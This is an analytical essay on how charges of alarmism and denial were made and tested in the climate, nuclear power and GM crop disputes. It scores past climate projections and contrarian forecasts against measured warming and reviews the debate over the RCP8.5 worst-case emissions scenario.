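# Charges of alarmism and denial in the climate, nuclear power and GMO disputes, and what they suggest about AI risk

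## What charges of alarmism and denial claim, and how the three disputes began

The disputes over climate change, nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) crops have run for decades, and in each the two sides have traded much the same accusations. A charge of alarmism is the claim that someone overstates a danger, and a charge of denial is the claim that someone rejects well-supported evidence of either danger or safety. The accuser usually adds a diagnosis of the other person's motives, saying that the alarmist is frightened or wants attention, or that the denier is being paid or cannot bear the truth. The diagnosis is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

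The two parts of such a charge, one about the facts and one about the motive, can be true or false independently. Suppose an oil company pays a consultant who argues that a forecast of warming is too high, and a critic replies that the forecast is sound and the consultant only says otherwise for the money. The consultant may be saying it for the money and still be right about the forecast. Or he may have made an honest mistake in his calculations that had nothing to do with the money. Temperature measurements can settle whether the forecast was sound, but not why the consultant disputed it.

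In practice, accusers tend to run the parts of a charge together. Monbiot (2004), a British newspaper columnist, attacked the BBC's climate coverage in *The Fossil Fools*. He quoted advice that the pollster Frank Luntz had written for US Republicans, to make "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". He then said that two commentators, whom he mocked as "Professors Hitchens and Phillips", could be expected to do what they were told. The advice is good evidence that someone in politics wanted to keep doubt alive, but it is no evidence that either commentator took instructions.

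Critics of the anti-nuclear side do the same. *Epidemiology Without Biology* (2016) attacks the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose and that no dose is safe. The paper blames the model for mass "radiophobia", a fear of radiation out of proportion to its danger, and adds that people can easily manipulate this fear for "self-serving and harmful ends". Radiation biology and surveys can test the claim about radiophobia, but testing the claim about manipulation requires identifying a manipulator and finding evidence about that person.

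### False alarms, misses and the precautionary principle

People can raise a false alarm about a danger that does not exist, or miss one that does. Early X-ray use is a clear example of a miss. Radiologists used to test an X-ray tube by holding a hand between the tube and the screen. The European Environment Agency records that the German radiologist Albers-Schönberg suggested in 1903 that this was dangerous. The German Radiological Society did not publish the first protection rules until 1913. By the end of the 1950s, exposure had killed at least 359 early radiation workers, according to a United Nations booklet cited by The Wire Science.

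Eighty years later there was also a false alarm about radiation. After the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, some pregnant women far from the plant had abortions because they feared damage to the foetus. *Radiophobia* (Pastel 2002), a review by a US Army radiobiologist, reports that voluntary abortions in Switzerland rose 60 percent that June. Lindberg (2021), a researcher on radiation risk in London, finds no evidence that such tiny doses threatened a foetus. He also notes, however, that abortions did not rise in Sweden, Norway or Hungary.

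Acting on weaker evidence means missing fewer real dangers but raising more false alarms, so nobody can eliminate both errors. The sensible threshold for acting depends on how much harm each error does. If a measure costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20, it saves more than it costs on average whenever the chance of the danger is above one in twenty. A planner who takes that measure against ten separate dangers, each with a one-in-ten chance of being real, should expect about nine false alarms, but she should also expect to spend 10 units and save 20. So a danger that never arrived is weak evidence of alarmism if the person who warned of it gave it modest odds, and much stronger evidence if he called it certain.

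The precautionary principle is an attempt to write this reasoning into law. Its best-known official wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which GDRC's commentary *The Rio Declaration* calls the first global codification of the idea. Under Principle 15, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective action to protect the environment. A decade later, Luntz gave nearly the opposite advice.

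The wording is more cautious than its reputation suggests. The damage must be serious, the measure must be cost-effective, and states need apply the approach only "according to their capabilities". But it sets no probability at which a threat begins to count, and it gives no guidance on measures that bring serious dangers of their own, as when a country closes a nuclear plant and burns coal instead. Campaigners for emission cuts, for a nuclear phase-out and for a ban on GM crops can all appeal to it.

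### How each dispute began

Scientists had warned about carbon dioxide for decades, but the public dispute over climate dates from 23 June 1988, when the NASA climatologist James Hansen addressed a US Senate committee during a drought and heat wave. Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, put the probability of a chance warming as large as the one observed at about 1 percent, and so was 99 percent confident that the warming trend was real. He claimed "a high degree of confidence" in the link to the greenhouse effect, without giving a number, and did not blame any particular drought on it. The Associated Press, in a report it republished thirty years later (Associated Press, 2018), told readers there was only a 1 percent chance he was wrong about the cause, though it correctly reported what he said about drought. According to Grist, surveys in the months after his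 testimony found that 68 percent of respondents had heard of the greenhouse effect, up from 38 percent in 1981, and members of Congress had introduced 32 climate-related bills by the end of the year.

Opponents called Hansen an alarmist. In January 1989 the climatologist Patrick Michaels published "The Greenhouse Climate of Fear" in the *Washington Post*, and Hansen answered in February that he was not being an alarmist. Nerlich (2013) points out in *Moderation impossible*, a linguist's history of the word "alarmist", that Michaels did not doubt the greenhouse effect; he thought it beneficial to life on earth and feared the policies more. Michaels quoted Senator Al Gore's complaint that contrarians were "hurting our ability to respond". The charges of alarmism and denial were therefore both in print within a year, although nobody had yet used the word "denier".

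The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, issued its first report in 1990. Meadows, a systems scientist and columnist, counted 170 scientists from 25 countries in its scientific working group. She quoted one of them, the British climatologist Christopher Folland, who said that only in America had "a few extreme viewpoints" taken centre stage. Hansen had told the senators that the greenhouse effect was already detectable, but the panel, as the IPCC (2007) later acknowledged, put unequivocal detection more than a decade away. Someone who said in 1990 that Hansen had gone beyond the evidence on detection was therefore agreeing with the official assessment, not denying climate science.

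In the nuclear dispute, the charge of irrational fear is older than the famous accidents. Slides from the University of Bath (2020) quote a 1965 call for public education and a 1971 statement that "Today irrational fear predominates". The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania followed in March 1979, the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, and the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011. Supporters of nuclear power accused the public and the green movement of panic, while opponents accused operators and governments of hiding harm.

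Soviet officials gave critics good reason to accuse them of denial. They insisted that Chernobyl had damaged the health only of the two dozen firefighters who died of acute radiation poisoning, according to an article from the AAUP, the American university professors' association. A researcher writing in Physics World found dozens of collections on the accident's medical effects in the Ukrainian archives, though staff had told her she would find nothing. The collections included letters from doctors about widespread chronic illness. The letters show that the health ministry had alarming reports, but not that radiation caused the illness. After Fukushima, governments in Germany, Switzerland and Belgium revived plans to abandon nuclear power, as Nuclear Engineering International reported that year, while British opinion stayed about evenly split in polls.

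The GM dispute started among the scientists who made the technology. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists under Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the work could resume under containment that matched the risk. A slow-softening tomato went on sale in the United States in 1994, and American farmers began planting Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soya on a large scale in 1996. The first shipments of the soya reached Europe that autumn, months after the British government had admitted a probable link between "mad cow" disease and a fatal illness in people, after years of assurances that beef was safe. Greenpeace and other campaigners, with much of the British press, warned of "Frankenstein foods". Supermarkets dropped GM ingredients,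 and in June 1999 several European governments said they would block new approvals, which did not resume until 2004. Companies and many biologists called the warnings scaremongering. The campaigners replied that industry and regulators were denying risks that nobody had properly looked for.

Environmental groups gave the warnings in all three disputes, so the charge of alarmism has nearly always been made against them. The charge of denial has fallen on different groups, because accusers use it against whoever departs from the main scientific bodies. In 2015, for example, the Greenpeace campaigner Kert Davies said with satisfaction that "it actually does hurt to be called a denier". A year later more than a hundred Nobel laureates in effect charged Greenpeace itself with denial, though they didn't use the word. They signed an open letter that accused it of misrepresenting the risks and benefits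 of GM crops and urged it to recognise the findings of scientific bodies.

### Where the labels come from

According to Yale Climate Connections' *The List Goes On ... and On ... and On* (2012), "denier" entered English in 1475 and for centuries was mainly a theological term, as in "Deniers of Christ Jesus". Freud's translators later gave "denial" the sense of refusing to accept a painful truth, so the word also implies a diagnosis. *There's no denying this label packs a political punch*, a history of the climate use by the journalist Chemnick (2015), traces the first press reference to a climate "denier" to a 1997 *Guardian* article by Jeremy Leggett. It traces the phrase "climate denier" to a 2003 *New Statesman* piece by George Marshall and Mark Lynas, who wanted the words to sting. Lynas later accused the anti-GM movement, to which he had belonged, of being anti-science. In Nerlich's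 press counts, "skeptic" appeared nearly twice as often as "denier" in 2009 but less often in 2013. The English-language press used "denier" 10 times in 2000 and 3,183 times in 2014, though some of that increase may come from growth in the press archives.

The usual objection to the word "denier" is that it echoes Holocaust denial. In February 2007 the *Boston Globe* columnist Ellen Goodman wrote that "global warming deniers are now on a par with Holocaust deniers". A writer in National Review who accepted that warming was real rejected the comparison as indefensible and blamed a "funding-hungry scientific community". Scientific American's *Climate Deniers, You're Climate Deniers* reports that Myron Ebell, who led a coalition of groups opposed to climate regulation, told a panel that the label "is meant to be offensive".

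The National Center for Science Education defends the word in *A Very Particular Pedigree*, pointing out that it is far older than the Holocaust and common in the research literature. A *Guardian* columnist, in a piece reprinted by Common Dreams (2009), said he intended no link to the Holocaust. The word is indeed that old, but its age does not settle what listeners hear in it now. Joe Romm, a prominent climate blogger who is Jewish, lamented its echo of the Holocaust in 2012 and proposed "delayer" or "disinformer" instead, but by 2015 he told Chemnick that he saw no taint. Some of the accused do not mind the word. Richard Lindzen, an atmospheric physicist at MIT, told the BBC in 2010 that he preferred "denier" to "skeptic", since scepticism implies a strong case to be sceptical of.

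"Alarmist" has changed from praise to insult. Edmund Burke used it with approval in 1793, when he urged his allies to remain "vigorous alarmists" about the French revolutionaries. Nerlich finds the word applied to climate in a 1980 newspaper, and similar attacks around 1972 on *The Limits to Growth*, which used computer modelling to warn that resources could run out. People who make the charge often compare their opponents' views to religion. Jaspal, Nerlich and Van Vuuren (2015) found in *Embracing and resisting climate identities in the Australian press* that Australian sceptics portrayed mainstream climate science as a catastrophist cult.

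"Radiophobia" sounds like a medical term. According to Lindberg, its first known use, in 1903, concerned radio waves, and it became attached to ionising radiation in the late 1950s. It spread widely in the Soviet Union after Chernobyl, where Pastel notes that it was usually used "in a pejorative manner". He objects that a clinical phobia requires the patient to recognise the fear as excessive, which people cannot judge when they cannot see radiation, do not know their dose and face uncertain long-term effects. He also thinks that radiation probably did not directly cause many of their symptoms, which did not track the dose. People could therefore have been wrong about the cause of their symptoms without having a phobia. *The improvised expert*, a study of a workshop held in Japan, describes how a ruder equivalent, "radiation brain", caught on there after Fukushima. In *Radiophobia*, Lindberg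 and Archer (2021) call the public's discomfort rational given the imagery around radiation. They would stop using the word as a reproach but keep it as a name for the gap between expert and public views.

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816 and signed their threats with the name of Ned Ludd, who was probably mythical. The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in 1952 that machine-breaking was largely a way of bargaining with employers, so the modern meaning of "Luddite", a person with an unreasoning fear of technology, is doubtful even for the original Luddites. By 1959, C. P. Snow was applying the word to literary intellectuals. Supporters of GM crops later used it against anti-GM campaigners, and a Washington technology think tank gave a mock "Luddite" award each year. The award for 2015 went to people who warned of an AI catastrophe.

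### Judging a charge

Four questions decide how far a charge was right, and both sides have to answer them.

A forecast should be judged by the date and conditions it specified. Hansen ran three scenarios in 1988, from business as usual to "draconian emission cuts", and only the one closest to actual emissions can count for or against him. Bradley (2023), in *Global Warming Has Begun, Expert Tells Senate*, a post on a free-market energy blog, compared the 1988 press figure of 3 to 9 degrees Fahrenheit with a recorded 1 degree and wrote of exaggeration. But the press figure was for 2025 to 2050, a period that had not yet begun.

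A person can be right about the temperature or the radiation dose and still badly overestimate or underestimate the harm it causes. Michaels and Hansen disagreed mainly about the harm.

A charge of alarmism or denial offers an explanation for an opponent's mistake. Testing that explanation requires evidence from payments, private letters or surveys of what people knew and felt, because showing that the opponent was mistaken does not show why.

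Another question is whether the accused changed their views when the evidence changed. The Berkeley physicist Richard Muller, a longtime critic of climate research, co-wrote a study that confirmed the warming and told *Wall Street Journal* readers in October 2011 that they should no longer be sceptics. This question is useful only if the label has a fixed meaning. Davies wanted "denial" to include denying "that we need to move quickly". By that definition, someone who comes to accept every IPCC finding but opposes a particular carbon rule is still a denier.

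## Climate projections and contrarian forecasts scored against measured warming

Climate research offers the most material for checking forecasts against their own dates and conditions, because scientists have published numerical projections since 1970. A projection is a forecast that holds only if stated conditions come about, usually a path of emissions. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) scored 17 of them. They found 14 by searching for papers from before the early 1990s that projected both future temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels behind them, then added the main projection from each of the first three IPCC reports, the last of which came out in 2001. They scored each projection from its publication to the end of 2017, or to the end of the model run if that came earlier.

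Starting the comparison at publication makes the test hard, because nobody in 1975 could adjust a model to the temperatures of 2005. A good fit to earlier temperatures proves little, since modellers know those temperatures when they adjust their models.

### Warming against time, then warming against forcing

The first test compared projected warming with measured warming over the same years, using five temperature records. A projection passed if the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference included zero. Ten of the 17 passed. Four overestimated warming: a 1977 projection by the economist William Nordhaus, a 1981 projection by Schneider and Thompson, and two of the three scenarios in Hansen's 1988 paper. Three underestimated it: a 1971 projection by Rasool and Schneider, a 1981 projection by Hansen, and the remaining 1988 scenario.

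A modeller can get the physics right and still fail this test, because the temperature also depends on how much fuel people burn. The second test therefore compared warming with the change in radiative forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors, in watts per square metre. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts. The measure is:

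implied transient response = 3.7 × temperature change / forcing change

Suppose a modeller expected forcing to rise by 2 watts per square metre and temperature by 1 degree, but forcing rose by 1 watt and temperature by half a degree. The forecast warming was twice the actual warming. But the ratio of warming to forcing was the same in the forecast and in reality, and implies 1.85 degrees of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The modeller overestimated emissions but correctly estimated how strongly the climate responds to forcing.

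Fourteen of the 17 passed this second test. Of the other three, Mitchell's 1970 projection and Hansen's lowest scenario gave too much warming per unit of forcing, and Rasool and Schneider's 1971 calculation gave too little. Schneider himself identified its faults four years later, and his 1981 version was far more accurate.

The second test can also lower a projection's score. Mitchell's temperature projection was almost exactly right, but only because two errors cancelled out. His model warmed too much for a given forcing, and he left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide. Several other projections from the 1970s were also accurate partly because their errors cancelled out.

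There are two reasons to be cautious about the figure of 14. Past forcing is uncertain, mainly because the cooling effect of aerosols (fine particles of pollution) is hard to measure, and wide error bars make a test easier to pass. Also, one of the four researchers, Gavin Schmidt, works at the NASA institute where Hansen built his model. However, the researchers put their data and code online. They also left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of the main count because ten years was too short to judge it, although including it would have added a recent and well-known model.

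### Hansen's three scenarios

Hansen's Scenario A was a deliberate high extreme, much as RCP8.5 became in later research, and he wrote that its emissions "must eventually be on the high side of reality". He called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". Scenario C assumed drastic cuts that would keep forcing roughly constant after 2000.

None of the three scenarios matched what happened. Forcing rose 97 percent faster in A than in the best estimate of the real world, and 27 percent faster in B. Most of the excess in B came from methane and halocarbons, which include the refrigerants that caused the ozone hole. Temperature in B rose about 54 percent faster than in reality. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model still warmed about a fifth too much even after the correction for forcing. That is within the uncertainty, and Hausfather and colleagues count it as a pass. The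 extra warming also fits the model's climate sensitivity (the eventual warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide), which was 4.2 degrees, against the IPCC's present best estimate of 3.

Estimates of the correction have changed over time. *Lindzen Illusion #2* (dana1981, 2011), a post on Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate contrarians, relied on Schmidt's earlier estimate that the forcing in Scenario B was only about 10 percent too high. A larger forcing error accounts for more of the overshoot.

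Critics have emphasized the overshoot. Michaels, who in 1989 had accused Hansen of spreading fear, was still attacking the projection in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2018. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, wrote under Gavin Schmidt's post *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that the new paper confirmed that "the Hansen forecasts ran hot". He accepted that nobody could fault Hansen for failing to predict energy use. Schmidt concluded that the models did remarkably well "once you correct for small errors in the projected forcings", but errors of 27 and 97 percent are not small.

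A senator who took Hansen's Scenario B as the likely future would have expected 50% more warming than occurred, and the charge of alarmism is fair on that point. It does not apply to the claim that greenhouse gases were warming the planet at a substantial rate. By 2017, measured warming lay between Scenarios B and C, within Hansen's projected range.

### The skill score and the contrarian forecasts

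Passing or failing is a crude verdict, so Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. It compares the error of a forecast with the error of somebody who had forecast no change at all. For a single trend the sum is:

skill = 1 − (size of the forecast's error / size of the no-change forecast's error)

A forecast's score is 1 minus its error divided by the error of a forecast of no change. A perfect forecast scores 1, one no better than the no-change forecast scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In dana1981's comparison, Scenario B projected 0.26 degrees of warming per decade since 1984, and the measured rate was 0.20. Scenario B missed by 0.06 and a no-change forecast would have missed by 0.20, so Scenario B scores 1 − 0.06/0.20 = 0.70.

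Hausfather and colleagues gave Hansen's Scenario B a skill score of only 0.48 on temperature, or 0.79 once forcing is taken into account. The average across the projections was 0.69 on both tests. dana1981's score of 0.70 for Scenario B is higher than 0.48 mostly because of the choice of data. dana1981 started in 1984, four years before the forecast appeared, and averaged a land-only record with a global one, although land warms faster than sea. The 0.48 is therefore the better guide to Hansen's forecast.

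dana1981 also compared contrarian forecasts with measurements, and the same sum works on those.

| Forecast | Period | Projected change (°C) | Measured change (°C) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen, Scenario B | per decade from 1984 | +0.26 | +0.20 | 0.70 |
| Lindzen, critic's reconstruction | per decade from 1984 | +0.01 to +0.02 | +0.20 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Akasofu | 2000 to 2011 | −0.02 | +0.10 | −0.20 |
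| Easterbrook, milder cooling | 2000 to 2010 | −0.19 | +0.12 | −1.6 |
| Easterbrook, stronger cooling | 2000 to 2010 | −0.38 | +0.12 | −3.2 |

The geologist Don Easterbrook had predicted global cooling since 1998. According to dana1981's post on him in the series *Lessons from Past Climate Predictions* (2011), he assumed that one of two earlier cool spells, 1945 to 1977 or 1880 to 1915, would repeat itself. Syun-Ichi Akasofu, a geophysicist at the University of Alaska, thought the planet was warming by half a degree per century as it recovered from the Little Ice Age, a cold period that ended in the nineteenth century. He added a natural cycle of about 60 years, which he expected to hold temperatures down after 2000.

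As with the IPCC's 2007 report, ten or eleven years is too short for a firm verdict on these forecasts. The measured change over that decade was also small, so even a modest miss produces a large negative score. In a post on Akasofu, dana1981 conceded that Akasofu's prediction had "not been terribly inaccurate yet". A reader of the post defended Akasofu by pointing out that astronomers forecast the sunspot cycle long before anybody could explain it. That is a reasonable defence of the method, though the skill score doesn't depend on the method. But the later record doesn't support his forecast. The world has warmed by 0.28 degrees per decade over the past 30 years, and even Akasofu's underlying trend of 0.05, without the cycle, scores only about 0.18 against that.

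John McLean, an Australian critic of climate science, predicted that 2011 would be as cool as 1956. Measured from 1956, this is a forecast of no change, so it automatically scores 0. The score falls far below zero when measured from 2010, because half a century of warming would have had to disappear in a year. *Comparing Global Temperature Predictions* (2011), dana1981's summary of the series, singles out McLean's forecast as the worst of the contrarian ones. It also identifies William Kellogg's 1979 projection as a mainstream failure.

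Lindzen's row should not count as a forecast, because he never published one. dana1981 built the curve from remarks in a 1989 talk at MIT, in which Lindzen said that the warming since 1880 was more likely "0.1 degree plus or minus 0.3 degree", and dana1981 labelled the curve an interpretation. Several readers objected that Lindzen was talking about the quality of the old data. But he did make a forecast in the same talk, though without a number, when he said it seemed unlikely that greenhouse warming would become as large as natural variability over the next century. dana1981 put natural variability at 0.2 to 0.3 degrees over a few decades, and the world has warmed by much more than that since 1989.

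### Bets

Both sides of a bet must agree in advance on a date, a data source and a rule for deciding who was right. In an early bet, made in 1989, Hansen and Hugh Ellsaesser, an atmospheric scientist who doubted the warming, staked $100 on whether a new temperature record would be set within three years. The record came in 1990, and Ellsaesser paid the following January, according to Gavin Schmidt's roundup *Don't climate bet against the house* (2021).

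James Annan, a British climate scientist then working in Japan, offered a much larger bet in 2005. Waldman (2018) reports in *Scientists bet $10K on the climate. Guess who lost* that seven prominent contrarians turned him down before two Russian solar physicists, Galina Mashnich and Vladimir Bashkirtsev, accepted. They bet $10,000 on whether 2012 to 2017 would be warmer than 1998 to 2003. The terms slightly favoured the Russians, because the earlier period began with a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide. Annan won clearly, but the Russians never paid him. Bashkirtsev proposed another bet for $100,000, which Annan refused.

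Lindzen had also been willing to bet on cooling, but only at 50 to 1, where he would win $10,000 or lose $200. A bet at those odds pays off on average if the chance of cooling is above about 2 percent. Annan concluded that such people "didn't believe what they were saying". The bets support that conclusion only weakly, because a person who asks for generous odds may just be bargaining, and a person who declines may dislike gambling or doubt that the loser will pay. Myron Ebell told Waldman that he had no money to bet. The Russians accepted a large stake, which suggests that they did believe in cooling, whatever one thinks of their conduct afterwards.

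Annan and the climate economist Chris Hope bet members of the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group that rejects mainstream climate science, that 2015 would be warmer than 2008. Annan and Hope won £2,000 in 2016.

Annan lost one bet, described in a reader's comment under Schmidt's roundup. In 2008 he bet £100 against David Whitehouse, a science writer linked to the same foundation, that at least one year from 2008 to 2011 would be warmer than 1998. They used the British HadCRUT3 record, which covered the Arctic poorly, and the BBC radio programme *More or Less* was the umpire. The warmest of the four years, 2010, was 0.48 degrees above the record's baseline, compared with 0.55 for 1998. The reader claims that Annan would have won on any other temperature record, but Whitehouse won fairly because both men had agreed to use HadCRUT3. His win is weak evidence against the warming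 trend, since one strong El Niño can outweigh a decade or so of warming.

The scoring rule matters as much as the temperature record. In 2007 the forecasting specialist Scott Armstrong challenged Al Gore to bet on the IPCC's warming trend against Armstrong's forecast of no change. Gore ignored him, and Armstrong kept score alone. He took the IPCC's forecast to be 0.3 degrees per decade, when it was closer to 0.2, and awarded each month to whichever forecast was nearer the measured temperature. The two forecasts start at the same point, so for years the monthly results depend on the weather. By early 2021 the no-change forecast was still ahead, although the satellite record Armstrong had chosen showed warming of more than 0.3 degrees per decade since 2007.

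### Dates for an ice-free Arctic, and models that run hot

Some people who warned about climate change made forecasts as poor as Easterbrook's. The best known predicted when the Arctic would have its first summer without sea ice. In 2007 the BBC reported a projection by Wieslaw Maslowski, an oceanographer at the US Naval Postgraduate School, that this would happen by 2013. Al Gore told the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009 that there was a 75 percent chance of an ice-free summer within five to seven years, citing Maslowski, who disowned the figure. Peter Wadhams, a Cambridge sea-ice researcher, expected one in 2015 or 2016.

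All those dates passed, and millions of square kilometres of ice remained each September. The ice covered more ocean in September 2013 than in September 2007, so a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than Maslowski's, and his skill score is below zero.

Other climate scientists expected this and bet on it. William Connolley, an early contributor to RealClimate, the blog where Gavin Schmidt writes, often won by assuming that summer ice would keep shrinking along a straight line. He won one of his bets, alongside Annan and another bettor, against the climate blogger Joe Romm, though Schmidt noted in 2021 that it had yet to pay out. The ice was declining, as scientists had warned, but the claim that it was about to collapse was a false alarm.

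The newest climate models have, on average, warmed too fast. Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, a repost of a December 2025 article by Hausfather, compares three generations of models with warming since 1970. The models behind the IPCC's 2007 report matched it almost exactly, and those behind the 2013 report warmed about 10 percent too fast. The average of the latest generation, behind the 2021 report, warmed 23 to 25 percent too fast because some of its models have a climate sensitivity above 5 degrees. Its skill score is roughly 0.76, lower than the scores of the two older sets.

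The IPCC noticed this and did not use the plain average of the models for its 2021 projections. Hausfather and others proposed leaving out the "hot models", whose short-term response to carbon dioxide was outside the likely range, and the remaining models match the warming measured since 1970. Leaving out the hot models is a sensible way to forecast, but the match is weak evidence of forecasting skill because the researchers already knew the temperature record when they chose the filter. Much of the comparison for all three generations of models is also hindsight, since modellers ran even the oldest set in about 2004, using measured greenhouse gas levels up to 2000.

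Critics are right that the latest climate models overstate warming since 1970. For trends that start after about 2000, however, measured warming is near or above the top of the range in the 2013 generation of models, and slightly faster than the average of the newest models.

### Warming up to 2026, and whether it has sped up

In 2024 the world was more than 1.5 degrees warmer than in the late nineteenth century, the first calendar year above that level. November 2026 was the first month above 2 degrees. *The first month above 2C* (Hausfather, 2026) reports 2.05 degrees for that month in ERA5, the European Copernicus programme's temperature dataset, which begins in 1940. The previous monthly record, set in December 2023, was more than a quarter of a degree lower. *Clima de pe Terra s-a încălzit în noiembrie cu peste 2°C* (Digi24, 2026) gives an average of 1.57 degrees for the first eleven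 months of 2026, about the same as 2024.

The targets in the 2015 Paris Agreement refer to long-term warming, so a single month at 2 degrees does not breach them. The IPCC measures long-term warming as a 20-year average, which is now 1.4 to 1.5 degrees. Hausfather estimates that November was 0.59 degrees above the long-term trend because of what may be the strongest El Niño ever measured. Other records may put the month just under 2 degrees, since they can differ from ERA5 by up to 0.1 degrees. If warming continues at recent rates, he expects the 20-year average to reach 2 degrees between 2043 and 2047.

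Researchers disagree about whether the warming has sped up. From the 1970s it ran at about 0.2 degrees per decade. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, tested five temperature records and found no acceleration in the raw data at the usual 95 percent confidence level, in agreement with a 2024 analysis by Beaulieu and colleagues. After they removed the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun, the acceleration passed 98 percent confidence in all five records, and the warming rate increased around 2013 or 2014.

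Foster and Rahmstorf were less successful in showing how fast the world is now warming. A smooth curve fitted to the adjusted data gives 0.25 to 0.29 degrees per decade at the end of the period, while two straight lines joined at a break give 0.34 to 0.42. Foster and Rahmstorf say the two estimates cannot both be right and prefer the second.

Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, a guest commentary on RealClimate, calls their methods generally sound but objects that nobody can remove natural variability perfectly and that they did not carry the uncertainty in the adjustment into their significance tests. He adds that climate models led scientists to expect some acceleration. The models' average warming rate is 0.18 degrees per decade for 2000 to 2012 and 0.30 for 2013 to 2025, although individual runs vary so much that the ranges for the two periods overlap. Live Science's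 *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* describes Hausfather and the statistician Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, as cautious about the finding. By December 2026 Hausfather's own fit to ERA5 gave 0.34 degrees per decade, but that fit ends in the middle of a record El Niño, which pushes the end of the curve up.

Contrarians claimed that warming paused between 1998 and 2012. Foster and Rahmstorf note that the slowdown was never statistically significant. Natural variability and a switch from ship to buoy measurements at sea accounted for much of it. Over the past 15 years, the raw trend has been about 0.4 degrees per decade, but Hausfather wrote in 2025 that some of this was also quite likely natural, and put the human-driven rate at about 0.27. That is still faster than the earlier rate, and the record does not support the claim of a pause.

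### The forecasts that contrarians did not make

dana1981 could not identify a single contrarian temperature forecast from before 2000. Mainstream scientists had by then published more than a dozen that anybody could check. Exxon's own scientists made projections too, though in internal documents. Judith Curry, a climatologist who often criticised the IPCC, wrote in 2012 that its 0.2 degrees per decade did "not seem like a good bet" for the coming decades. She gave no figure of her own, so she can be wrong about the IPCC's number without having a score.

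The few existing contrarian forecasts are a poor sample, because their critics collected them and predictions of cooling are easier to prove wrong than predictions of slight warming. A table of forecasts by Easterbrook, Akasofu and McLean therefore shows that the predictions of cooling failed, but it is little evidence about people like Michaels, who accepted the greenhouse effect and expected its consequences to be mild.

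The gap has probably hurt the moderate critics most. A forecast that is too cool gets the same skill score as one that is too warm by the same amount. A 1988 forecast of 0.14 degrees per decade would have missed dana1981's measured 0.20 by 0.06, as Hansen's did, and would also have scored 0.70. On the stricter figures in Hausfather and colleagues' paper, the same forecast might well have beaten Hansen's Scenario B, which scored 0.48.

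## The worst-case emissions scenario and the lukewarmers

Critics such as Michaels published few temperature forecasts, but later evidence can test some of their other claims. One was that climate researchers assumed far too much future coal burning. From 2011 that complaint centred on RCP8.5, the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" that energy modellers prepared for climate modellers. The 8.5 is the pathway's radiative forcing in 2100, in watts per square metre. In 2013 the IPCC projected that on this path the world would be 4.3°C warmer in 2081–2100 than in pre-industrial times, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C.

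### What the modellers assumed

*RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) describes a world of 12 billion people in 2100, with slow income growth, little trade in technology and no climate policy. Energy efficiency improves by 0.5 percent a year, half the average rate between 1940 and 2000. Renewables stay expensive because their cost falls by less than 10 percent each time capacity doubles. Energy demand nearly triples, and as easily reached oil runs short, people turn coal into liquid fuel. Coal use rises almost tenfold over the century. Later accounts give a fivefold or 6.5-fold rise, probably because they start from a later year, when the world was already burning much more coal.

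The worst-case scenario seemed more plausible in 2011 than it does now. Over the previous decade, carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 30 percent and coal use by nearly 50 percent, and clean alternatives were expensive in most countries. Even so, roughly nine in ten of the published scenarios without climate policy had lower radiative forcing.

Riahi and colleagues called RCP8.5 a "relatively conservative business as usual case". They meant the high end of the business-as-usual range, and Riahi later said he wished he had been clearer. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather 2019) traces how the phrase spread. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so it was the obvious choice for researchers comparing a world with policy to one without. The pathways' designers had warned against that comparison, because the four pathways rested on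 different assumptions about population and technology. They planned to replace the pathways with a fuller set of scenarios, but it arrived about five years late. By then hundreds of papers had called RCP8.5 business as usual.

Overestimating how much the world would warm without climate policy inflates the policy's apparent benefit. If the world would warm by 3.5 degrees without policy and by 2 degrees with it, policy prevents 1.5 degrees of warming. A study that used 4.5 degrees as the no-policy case would put the benefit at 2.5 degrees, which is two thirds too high.

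### The critics of RCP8.5

Some of the early criticism came from outside the mainstream. Kummer (2015), in a guest post on Judith Curry's website, accepted RCP8.5 as a worst case for cautious planning but called its use as the baseline a "material misrepresentation". He pointed out that the scenario assumes a population at the high end of United Nations forecasts.

Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017) made the academic case two years later in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal*, which examined the assumption that the world would go back to coal as oil and gas became scarce. Coal reserves are deposits that companies can extract at present prices with present technology, while resources also include undiscovered deposits and those too expensive to mine. The high scenarios need far more coal than the known reserves, so a modeller has to assume that better mining technology or higher prices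 will turn much of the resource into reserves. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi judged the fivefold increase "exceptionally unlikely".

Hausfather took up the argument. He and Ritchie wrote the Breakthrough Institute's *A 3C World Is Now "Business as Usual"* in 2019, and in January 2020 he published a commentary in *Nature* with Glen Peters of CICERO, a Norwegian climate research institute. In it, he and Peters asked colleagues to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and said it was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

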